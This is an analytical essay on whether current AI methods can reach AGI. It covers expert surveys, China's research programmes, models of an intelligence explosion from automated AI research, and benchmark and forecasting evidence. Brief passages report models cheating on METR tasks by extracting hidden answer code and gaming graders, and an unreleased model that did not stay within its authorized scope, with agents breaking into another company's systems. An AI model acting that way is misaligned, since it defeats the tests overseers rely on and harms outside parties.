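LeCun's main demand is **a model of how the world responds to actions**. A robot clearing a table in an unfamiliar kitchen has to foresee, before it moves, that tilting the tray will spill the glass. The embodied AI chapter of a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), explains why reading and watching may not be enough. A passive observer learns which events go together, whereas an agent that acts can test what causes what. Requiring a system to act is stricter than requiring it to learn from video, so the critics do not agree on the remedy. The same chapter says that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes, and it identifies no intrinsic obstacle so far to human-level embodied agents. LeCun would be wrong if a system built with present methods, and trained on pictures and robot practice as well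 as text, could do ordinary chores in an unfamiliar home after a few hours there.

**Forming new concepts** is the hardest to test. Solving an equation or proving an existing conjecture starts from a question that somebody has already framed. Fortune's report from Davos describes coming up with a breakthrough conjecture as "much harder". One possible test is to train a model only on what physicists had written by 1900 and see whether it arrives at special relativity. The surviving text from that period is small by today's standards, so failure would prove little, but success would be strong evidence that a model can form new concepts. A more practical refutation would be a definition or conjecture that an AI system proposed without direction and that specialists then adopted because it helped them. Proofs of known conjectures, including those among the AI-generated manuscripts of 2026, would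 not meet this standard, however difficult they were.

### The AAAI survey

The AAAI, a professional society of AI researchers, published the most widely quoted evidence that these doubts are common. For its March 2025 report, 24 experienced researchers examined 17 topics, and 475 people answered an accompanying survey. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

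The Decoder reports that 67 percent of respondents were in academia and 53 percent were in North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that another 19 percent worked for companies. The sample therefore leaned towards people who could not see the laboratories' unpublished methods, though they also had less financial stake in the answer than people who could. Brookings treats the 76 percent as a share of all 475 respondents, but it may be a share of fewer, because respondents could choose which themes to answer and only 31 percent answered the questions on embodied AI.

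The wording is broader than how people usually quote it. It covers every current approach, so it is a stronger claim than "language models will not reach AGI". It is also vaguer, because the meaning of "current" shifts as developers change their methods. A respondent in early 2025 who had bigger pre-training runs in mind was not judging a method dominated by reinforcement learning.

AGI on this demanding definition has not arrived, so no event has proved the survey's majority wrong. But most of the rise of reasoning models came after the respondents answered, and the newer training aims to improve long-term planning, one of the weaknesses listed in their report. The criticism that systems cannot learn continuously has held up better, since Globes still described this as a limit of the smartest models in August 2026. The 76 percent is best read as a record of informed opinion at one moment,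 and it is a poor basis for a plan made 18 months later.

### Could today's systems invent their successors?

In a stronger version of the argument, current systems also cannot find the ideas that would replace them. If forming new concepts is one of the missing capabilities, then AI researchers built by the present recipe lack what they need to go beyond it. Even a million copies could keep tuning the existing design without looking for an alternative. Frey's worry that language models fall back on the consensus in their training data supports the same conclusion. Karpathy gave it some practical support in October 2025, when he said that coding agents had been of little use on a small language model he was writing because they did poorly with code that nobody had written before. He pointed out that AI research consists of such code. His own report three months later suggests that this observation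 may soon be out of date.

In the talk that Marcus quotes, Altman bet that another architecture exists that would improve on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. Marcus reads this as a concession that AGI needs such a breakthrough. But Altman said only that he thought there was one to find, and by Marcus's account, Altman would use AI to help look for it.

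The stronger argument also assumes that an inventor must understand an idea before finding it. Evolution produced the brain through variation and selection, without any understanding. An AI system could search for architectures in a similar way wherever a small experiment can show which variant is better. This search would fail for ideas that help only in very large models, or that improve a quality nobody yet knows how to measure well, such as generalization. The argument is therefore strongest in those cases. It would be disproved if an AI system proposed a new architecture or learning rule without people steering it toward the idea, and leading laboratories adopted it in place of their own.

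Investors are already funding the search for new breakthroughs. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories that raised $23 billion over two years. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product. The sum is large for research that has produced so little yet, but it is less than Anthropic alone would spend on compute in nine months at its latest rate.

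### China's spread of bets

A state can mobilize for AGI more easily if its scientists agree on how to build it, and prominent scientists in China disagree. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, by Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University (2025), collects their statements and the related government plans.

Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, rejects the recipe outright. He likens China's achievements in language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences believes only systems that mirror the brain's structure will suffice, and he is building one from spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in timed pulses as neurons do. Others want to add to language models. Tang Jie, who founded the model developer Zhipu, thinks the scaling law "still has a long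 way to go" but does not expect it to be enough, and wants models to be embodied in the world. Huang Tiejun, the founder of another Beijing institute, expects to need a combination of large models, embodied systems and brain-inspired ones.

Chinese officials have supported several approaches to AI. In May 2023, Beijing's city government issued a plan that called for work on large models and on "new paths", including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. A vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said in March 2024 that China must pursue general AI in multiple ways. A month later, the Haidian district, home to more than 90 developers of large models, issued a three-year plan for embodied AI with humanoid robots. The central government also sponsors research on giving AI systems "values" meant to guide what they learn on their own and keep them in line with the needs of the people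 and the state.

Effort is probably spread less evenly across approaches than a list of programmes suggests. Four of the five items in the relevant part of Beijing's plan concerned large models, and the fifth covered all the new paths. Hannas and colleagues identified 24 Chinese papers on the flaws of language models, but several of these deal with better prompting or more efficient fine-tuning, which aim to fix language models rather than replace them. The scientists have their own interests too. Zhu founded his institute on the premise that language models are a dead end, so he is unlikely to recommend spending its budget on a larger one. Most of the statements also predate the reasoning models of 2025.

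Even so, the programmes differ in their goals as well as their methods. Haidian's plan aims to build robots that act in real surroundings, Zeng's programme aims to build a system that resembles the brain, and the work on values aims to build one whose judgements suit the state. Each goal needs its own equipment and its own measure of progress, so officials cannot rank the programmes on a single scale as they could rank language models by loss. A state can fund all of them while money is plentiful, but when it has to decide who gets the next large cluster of chips, its best-placed advisers will include the heads of the competing institutes.

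## The view that automated research makes invention purchasable

A government that cannot tell which of its scientists is right could avoid choosing between them if it could afford to test every approach. Some people who expect AI systems to take over AI research think this will become possible. They can accept that AGI, or whatever lies beyond it, depends on ideas nobody has had, and still think a planner can pay to have those ideas found. Their argument has four steps:

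1. Researchers find missing ideas by proposing possibilities and testing them, so more research effort finds them sooner.
2. AI systems can supply that effort.
3. The number of AI researchers at work depends on how much compute is available to run them.
4. Whoever has enough compute can therefore buy ideas, including ideas that nobody can yet describe.

### A workforce made of compute

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, at a time when a leading laboratory had a few hundred. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so 100 million researchers working around the clock would produce about 14 trillion tokens a day. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026)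 estimate that OpenAI alone can already generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. They assume that each researcher's working day takes more tokens, so they put the equivalent workforce at about 20 million, give or take a factor of ten.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of the quantity has therefore held up well. The quality is less certain, because both calculations assume an AI system that matches an expert researcher and costs no more to run than today's models. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

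Aschenbrenner expected a million times more research effort to make algorithmic progress only about ten times faster, mainly because compute for experiments would remain scarce. That would still compress a decade of progress into a year and make software about 100,000 times more efficient.

By 2026, senior figures at the laboratories were making similar predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that early results on reasoning models in 2023 convinced him he would live to see machines smarter than people. He also writes that internal results lead him to expect that "this speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". His expectation calls for the same caution as Altman's claim about AGI, but he and Jack Clark of Anthropic also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, in which they ask governments to monitor and constrain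 such a process. They expect AI systems to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, but call the evidence that an explosion would follow preliminary and sometimes mixed.

### The feedback model

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organization Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analyze the economics of AI systems doing all AI research while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. But they would make the easiest improvements first, so each one would take more work than the last.

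In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress is slowing down even though the workforce has doubled.

The returns to research, r, capture this balance in one number. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. The threshold follows from the definition:

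1. For efficiency to double once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before.
3. Efficiency has just doubled, so the same hardware runs twice as many researchers, who get through the work twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

When r is 1, this factor is 1 and progress continues at a steady pace. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes 100 days.

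| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 200 days | 729 days |
| 1 | 1 | 100 days | 500 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 63 days | 402 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 16 days | 243 days |

Five doublings, which make software 32 times more efficient, take less than twice as long when r is 0.8 as when it is 1.2, so narrowly missing the threshold matters less at first than the word "explosion" suggests. A large initial workforce could produce a burst of progress in either case. The difference grows with time, and at 1.2 the formula gives infinite efficiency after about two and a half years. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

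### What the estimates of r rest on

Nobody can measure r for automated researchers before they exist, so the estimates come from the record of human researchers. Chan and colleagues cite central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The figures come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an analysis for Epoch AI by Ho and Whitfill (2025), who used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort and compared it with the average rate at which algorithms became more efficient. The value is highest for language models, with a 90 percent interval from about 1.1 to 3.2. The other two intervals include values well below 1, and one runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

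Ho and Whitfill themselves criticize these data. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which are shortcuts between layers that came to language models from computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant. These faults could make the estimate of r too high or too low.

A more serious difficulty is that compute grew quickly throughout the period. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer helps large models much more than small ones, so some of the progress that seems to come from research effort may have depended on bigger computers. If so, r would be lower than the historical figure if hardware were fixed.

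Ho and Whitfill tried to allow for this with OpenAI figures for 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models in general improved about threefold. Weighting compute at two thirds of the research input and staff at one third gives an r of just under 1. That estimate applies when both inputs grow together, but automation with fixed hardware would increase only the labour. Under one standard assumption about how compute and labour combine, they calculate that correcting for this divides every estimate by three, which puts them all below 1. Chan and colleagues cite this work for an r above the threshold, but it also contains a plausible correction that would reverse that result.

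Eth and Davidson had been similarly uncertain. Their best guess for r was 1 to 4, which included generous allowances for improvements that efficiency figures don't include, such as better training after the first stage. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 once they held hardware constant.

How quickly progress accelerates also depends on how well researchers work in parallel. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses the more general formula 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. It equals 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation, but the averages they use imply a p of 1.4.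 Doubling the workforce would then make progress about 2.6 times faster, which is hard to reconcile with their own warning about duplicated effort. With the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months at a p of 1 and 44 months at a p of 0.5.

### How many years might fit into one

Davidson and Houlden used the feedback model to make a forecast. The forecast starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimated that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2, and assumed that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. They then ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges.

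| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, or between that version and o3. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to growing compute. Their model holds compute fixed, so better software would have to supply all of the progress. A real company would probably keep adding chips, which would speed up progress. On the other hand, they assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe.

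Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. For a planner worried about missing ideas, its main limitation is that it extrapolates the effort that has gone into making AI software more efficient and leaves out any radical change of method. It therefore helps estimate how fast AI researchers could improve a method that already works, but not how likely they would be to find a different one.

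### Whether AI systems can do the conceptual part

The argument applies to unknown ideas only if AI systems can do the conceptual part of research: framing new questions and thinking of possibilities that nobody has proposed. Suppose that today's researchers have a 2 percent chance each year of finding the idea that AGI requires, or about 18 percent over a decade. If AI systems multiplied the effort by 100 and the rate of discovery rose in proportion, the chance would reach 86 percent within one year and 98 percent within two. The discovery would still depend on luck, but a government could plan around those odds.

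The calculation fails if an AI system's attempts have no chance of producing the idea, because making a hundred times as many attempts would not help. In an intermediate case, people supply the concepts and AI systems do everything else. If the conceptual work takes a tenth of a project's time, automating the rest can make the project at most ten times faster. And if the project is waiting for an idea nobody has had, faster coding and testing may hardly shorten the wait.

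Aschenbrenner argues that AI research needs less inspiration than outsiders imagine. He describes the job as reading papers, thinking of questions, running experiments and interpreting the results, and he points out that some of the biggest advances were very simple. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, and the Chinchilla scaling law corrected an error in earlier work. But a simple idea can still be hard to find, and both examples improved an existing approach, so they offer less support for the claim that AI systems could find the new ways of learning that Sutskever or LeCun want.

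He is more persuasive about the advantages AI researchers would have over human ones. They could read every paper in the field and learn from each other's experiments, and a laboratory could train one and then copy it. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. Many people expected machines to lack this kind of judgement. It helps a laboratory choose among proposals, though someone still has to come up with them.

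The assumption also affects which target the argument applies to. Aschenbrenner's explosion begins once AGI exists, and Eth and Davidson's begins once AI systems can do all AI research, so both are mainly about going beyond AGI. Automated research could help a state reach AGI only if AI systems became good researchers while they were still worse than people at many other things. Chan and colleagues think this could happen, because AI research takes place mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success. It would not happen if the recipe's critics are right and research itself requires a capability that current systems lack.

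### Whether experiments run short of compute

The other necessary assumption is that there will be enough compute to test the ideas. Aschenbrenner considers limited compute the most important bottleneck. He says the best objection he has heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who argued that if more researchers would speed up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning should already be contributing more to the frontier. Bradbury's explanation is that they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replies that few of them work on the right problems and that they do not know the methods laboratories keep secret. Both explanations fit the facts, so the academics' limited contribution does not show which matters more.

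Aschenbrenner still thinks that AI researchers could get ten times as much out of the same compute. They could check every line of code before starting an experiment, and colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. They could also test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones, at least when the benefits appear at small scale. Chan and colleagues think the limited data available suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow along with the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025) gathered those data from four laboratories for *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

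A state that wanted to buy ideas would therefore have to pay for experiments as well as researchers, and both would draw on the same supply of chips. If it used nearly all the chips to run AI researchers, millions of those researchers would be waiting for their experiments to finish. Finding the right balance requires knowing how laboratories now divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report this breakdown.

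## Has scaling overcome the limits its critics named?

If scaled models lack something essential, more compute and training should stop helping on some tasks. Three measures that critics designed, or that people have cited as especially hard for these models, now have enough results to check this. The results bear mainly on AGI, because each measure targeted something the best models of the time could not do.

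### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the first two versions of Chollet's ARC puzzles, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Leading models scored below 10 percent on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out in March 2025. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the tests, reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24 percent, at 20 cents a task.

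ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal, predict what each move will do and plan ahead, so the test covers some of what LeCun means by a world model. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. People can solve every game, but no frontier model reached 1 percent in the launch results. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

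A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes the model's moves back to the game and controls what the model can remember. The dispute over harnesses began in July, when OpenAI investigated why its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

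OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarizes a long history so the model can continue from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the same scale.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter adds the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows Astra's scores on the semi-private games at different reasoning levels.

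| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore credits the scaffolding, the software around the model. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of help in July and reached only 38.3 percent, though on a different set of games. The model also mattered in the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent. The most widely shared comparison, between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, is misleading because it changes both the model and the harness.

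The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter shows what a buyer would get, since OpenAI trains and sells its models with these memory features. Other scaffolds may help as much. Strands Agents claims a score of 99.95 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with its own scaffold. The model scored 30.16 percent without it.

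Astra's efficiency is harder for the critics to explain than its score. Using the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. The result weakens the general claim that models need far more experience than people to learn something new, but doesn't settle it, because the action count excludes what Astra learned in training and its reasoning between moves. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

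### Research mathematics

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. QbitAI reports that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

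These scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, in an update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5 percent overall would have solved less than 9 percent of the rest.

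Models have also solved problems that nobody wrote as a test. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. If that is right, the model cannot have memorized the solution, because none existed. Test preparation therefore seems less likely to explain gains in mathematics than gains on puzzles.

### The length of tasks

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has the model attempt the same set. It then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

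In a revised table from January 2026, METR (2026) gave a 60-minute time horizon to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released shortly before the original paper. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and by May METR's chart showed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. When a model completes nearly all of them, little data shows where its success rate would fall to half. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) adds that the set contains few very long tasks and that METR has often had to guess how long people would need for them. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

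Choices in the analysis also matter more at this length. In March, METR reported that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had affected older models less. In June, METR found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was treated. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

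METR has since revised the measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where a task calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such work is also hard to score for reinforcement learning.

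### Two explanations for the gains

People who believe in the recipe can conclude that the limits were never fundamental, and that each low score only showed how far training had got by that date. The best evidence for this view is the work on open mathematical problems and the size of Astra's gain under fixed conditions in a single harness.

Sceptics can answer that developers targeted the tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that four frontier laboratories published ARC-AGI scores alongside their models in 2025, which gave them a commercial reason to do well. Sarma and colleagues find that leading tests often saturate within two years of release, and that material from many widely used tests has turned up in training data. High scores on one test also may not carry over to another. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.37 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. A general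 ability to learn new rules should have carried over better, although some of the drop probably came from a harness that made the model forget its reasoning.

New methods also contributed. *ARC Prize 2025* identifies the refinement loop as the year's main development. In a typical loop, a system writes a program that might solve the puzzle, tests it on the examples, and uses the errors to write a better one. Some entrants got competitive results from networks with only 7 million parameters and no pre-training. Those networks were a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's size, so success on these puzzles does not by itself show that scale was responsible.

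Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- **Old models in new harnesses.** Testers could run the leading models of March 2026 with the memory features that Astra had. High scores would mean that the original harness had hidden an existing ability, and low scores would point to better training.
- **First-day results on an unseen test.** A new kind of test, with adequate memory for every model from the start, would show how much ability transfers before developers can practise for it.
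- **Training records.** Developers could disclose how many ARC-like games they used in reinforcement learning, then train a smaller model without them and measure the difference.

The evidence partly supports both explanations. The balance between them hardly matters to a state that wants to match today's frontier, because practising for known tasks and building better scaffolds are both engineering. It matters more for AGI. If models mainly improve on abilities that developers have identified and can score, someone has to keep noticing which ones are missing, and nobody has a complete list of the abilities that "nearly all cognitive tasks" require.

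### Success half the time

A 50 percent success rate is useful when failures do little harm and are easy to spot, because the user can run the task again, but it is much less useful when each step depends on the one before. If nobody corrects mistakes along the way, a system that succeeds at each step half the time will finish about 3 percent of projects with five such steps. At 80 percent per step it finishes about a third, and at 99 percent about 95 percent.

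Results on everyday work are well below those on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update from November 2026 estimates that the company's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that people have to correct, so a user cannot always tell when to try again.

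The gap widens when users need more reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools, yet projections from METR's measure are 33 times longer. Some of that gap arises because METR bases its times on generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about threefold. Naam's figures therefore support the claim that real work is harder than tests more strongly than they support any exact estimate of the difference.

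Continual learning also remains a weak point. Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) lists it among the abilities where current systems are fragile, even though Legg gives a 50 percent chance of a minimal form of AGI by 2028. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that retained reasoning and summaries can help a model considerably within one game, but they provide no evidence that a model can keep building skill over months in a job.

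### Whether the owner can rely on the system

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but abandoned the plan because of safety concerns, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. An agent would fail in this way if its user asked it to look for weaknesses in one computer network and it went on to break into another, and greater skill at breaking in would make the failure worse.

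OpenAI evidently had a method for making the model capable, but that method had not produced a model the company was willing to release. Part of the difficulty may be the method itself, because it is far easier to check that a program passes its tests than to check that an agent did nothing its owner would have forbidden. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is the same problem on a small scale. An engineering target needs a measure of partial progress, and there is not yet a good measure of how well a model obeys in unforeseen situations.

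The decision to shelve the model also reflects how much risk OpenAI would accept. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another incident would have been damaging. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, but the short delay does not show that it had solved the problem. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review by Zvi Mowshowitz, found that the new version could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted. He also thought it was very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would reward. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

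A state would probably need more reliability than most commercial customers, because an army may be unable to undo what an agent does outside its orders, while a company can throw away a bad draft. A national project could therefore follow the recipe successfully and still produce a system that its own government was afraid to use.

### How forecasts have fared

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded from recent test results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest METR horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

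Claims that scaling had hit a wall have also held up poorly. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) fitted a curve to scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. It found that ten times more compute would soon add only one or two percentage points, and concluded that scale alone was no longer the path to AGI. But scores on any test flatten as they approach 100 percent, whether or not the underlying ability is still improving. Within a year, models had made their largest gains on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, where there was still room to improve.

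Expectations of sudden jumps have also failed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. The best model reached about three and a half hours. Progress had still sped up, with the horizon doubling roughly every 135 days, compared with 210 days over the longer record.

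The best-known fast forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025 and has since updated. Events are behind or ahead of it depending on the measure. Naam finds that the original scenario overstates by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that AI can do. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts events several months ahead of the scenario, because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

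Sarma and colleagues point out that too few forecasts have reached their dates for anyone to know which forecasters to trust. They advise governments to decide in advance which observable events would make them change their plans, such as an AI system becoming able to complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. METR's earlier set of tasks could not have shown when that happened, because its measurements stopped being reliable at 16 hours, or about two working days.

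## How much progress came from new ideas and how much from compute

Many forecasts of AI, including AI 2027, assume that training methods will keep improving at a steady rate regardless of chip supply. That assumption is risky if past gains came mostly from one or two ideas that helped more as compute increased. Where past gains came from matters mainly for reaching AGI and going beyond it, because a state that only wants to match today's frontier can copy existing methods.

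### How researchers measure a better method

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times as much compute an old method would need to match it. If the old method needs 3 × 10^21 FLOP of training to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10^21, the gain is 3. If the gain is the same at every scale, a developer who adopts the new method and still spends 3 × 10^21 FLOP gets a model that would have taken 9 × 10^21 FLOP with the old method.

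Gains can also change with scale. A method might have a gain of 3 in a small experiment and 30 in a very large run. Anyone who measured it each year on that year's largest models would see the gain rise, even if nobody had invented anything new.

How much progress is credited to algorithms also depends on the performance target. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that algorithms would have looked less important with an easier target, because early models could have reached it with more compute. If the target is hard enough, algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress, because early models might never reach it with any amount of compute.

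### Looking for the ideas behind the trend

The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a version of the 2022 scaling law in which better methods increase the effective size of a model and its data each year. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, or roughly 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they have since revised, tried to find the inventions responsible for this decline.

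Researchers first ran ablations, in which they undid one improvement, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the changes they tested, such as new ways of encoding word order, each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older design that transformers replaced, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Published estimates for changes they did not test, such as better data, raise the total to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of about 290 to explain.

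Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes to see whether the transformer's advantage grew with size. Avoidable loss scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. With those exponents, each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger. A transformer without several of the refinements made since 2017 had an exponent of −0.089, so those refinements hardly affected the exponent.

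The other change that depends on scale is Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its effect from the scaling law and extended all the results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a training run in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing of size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
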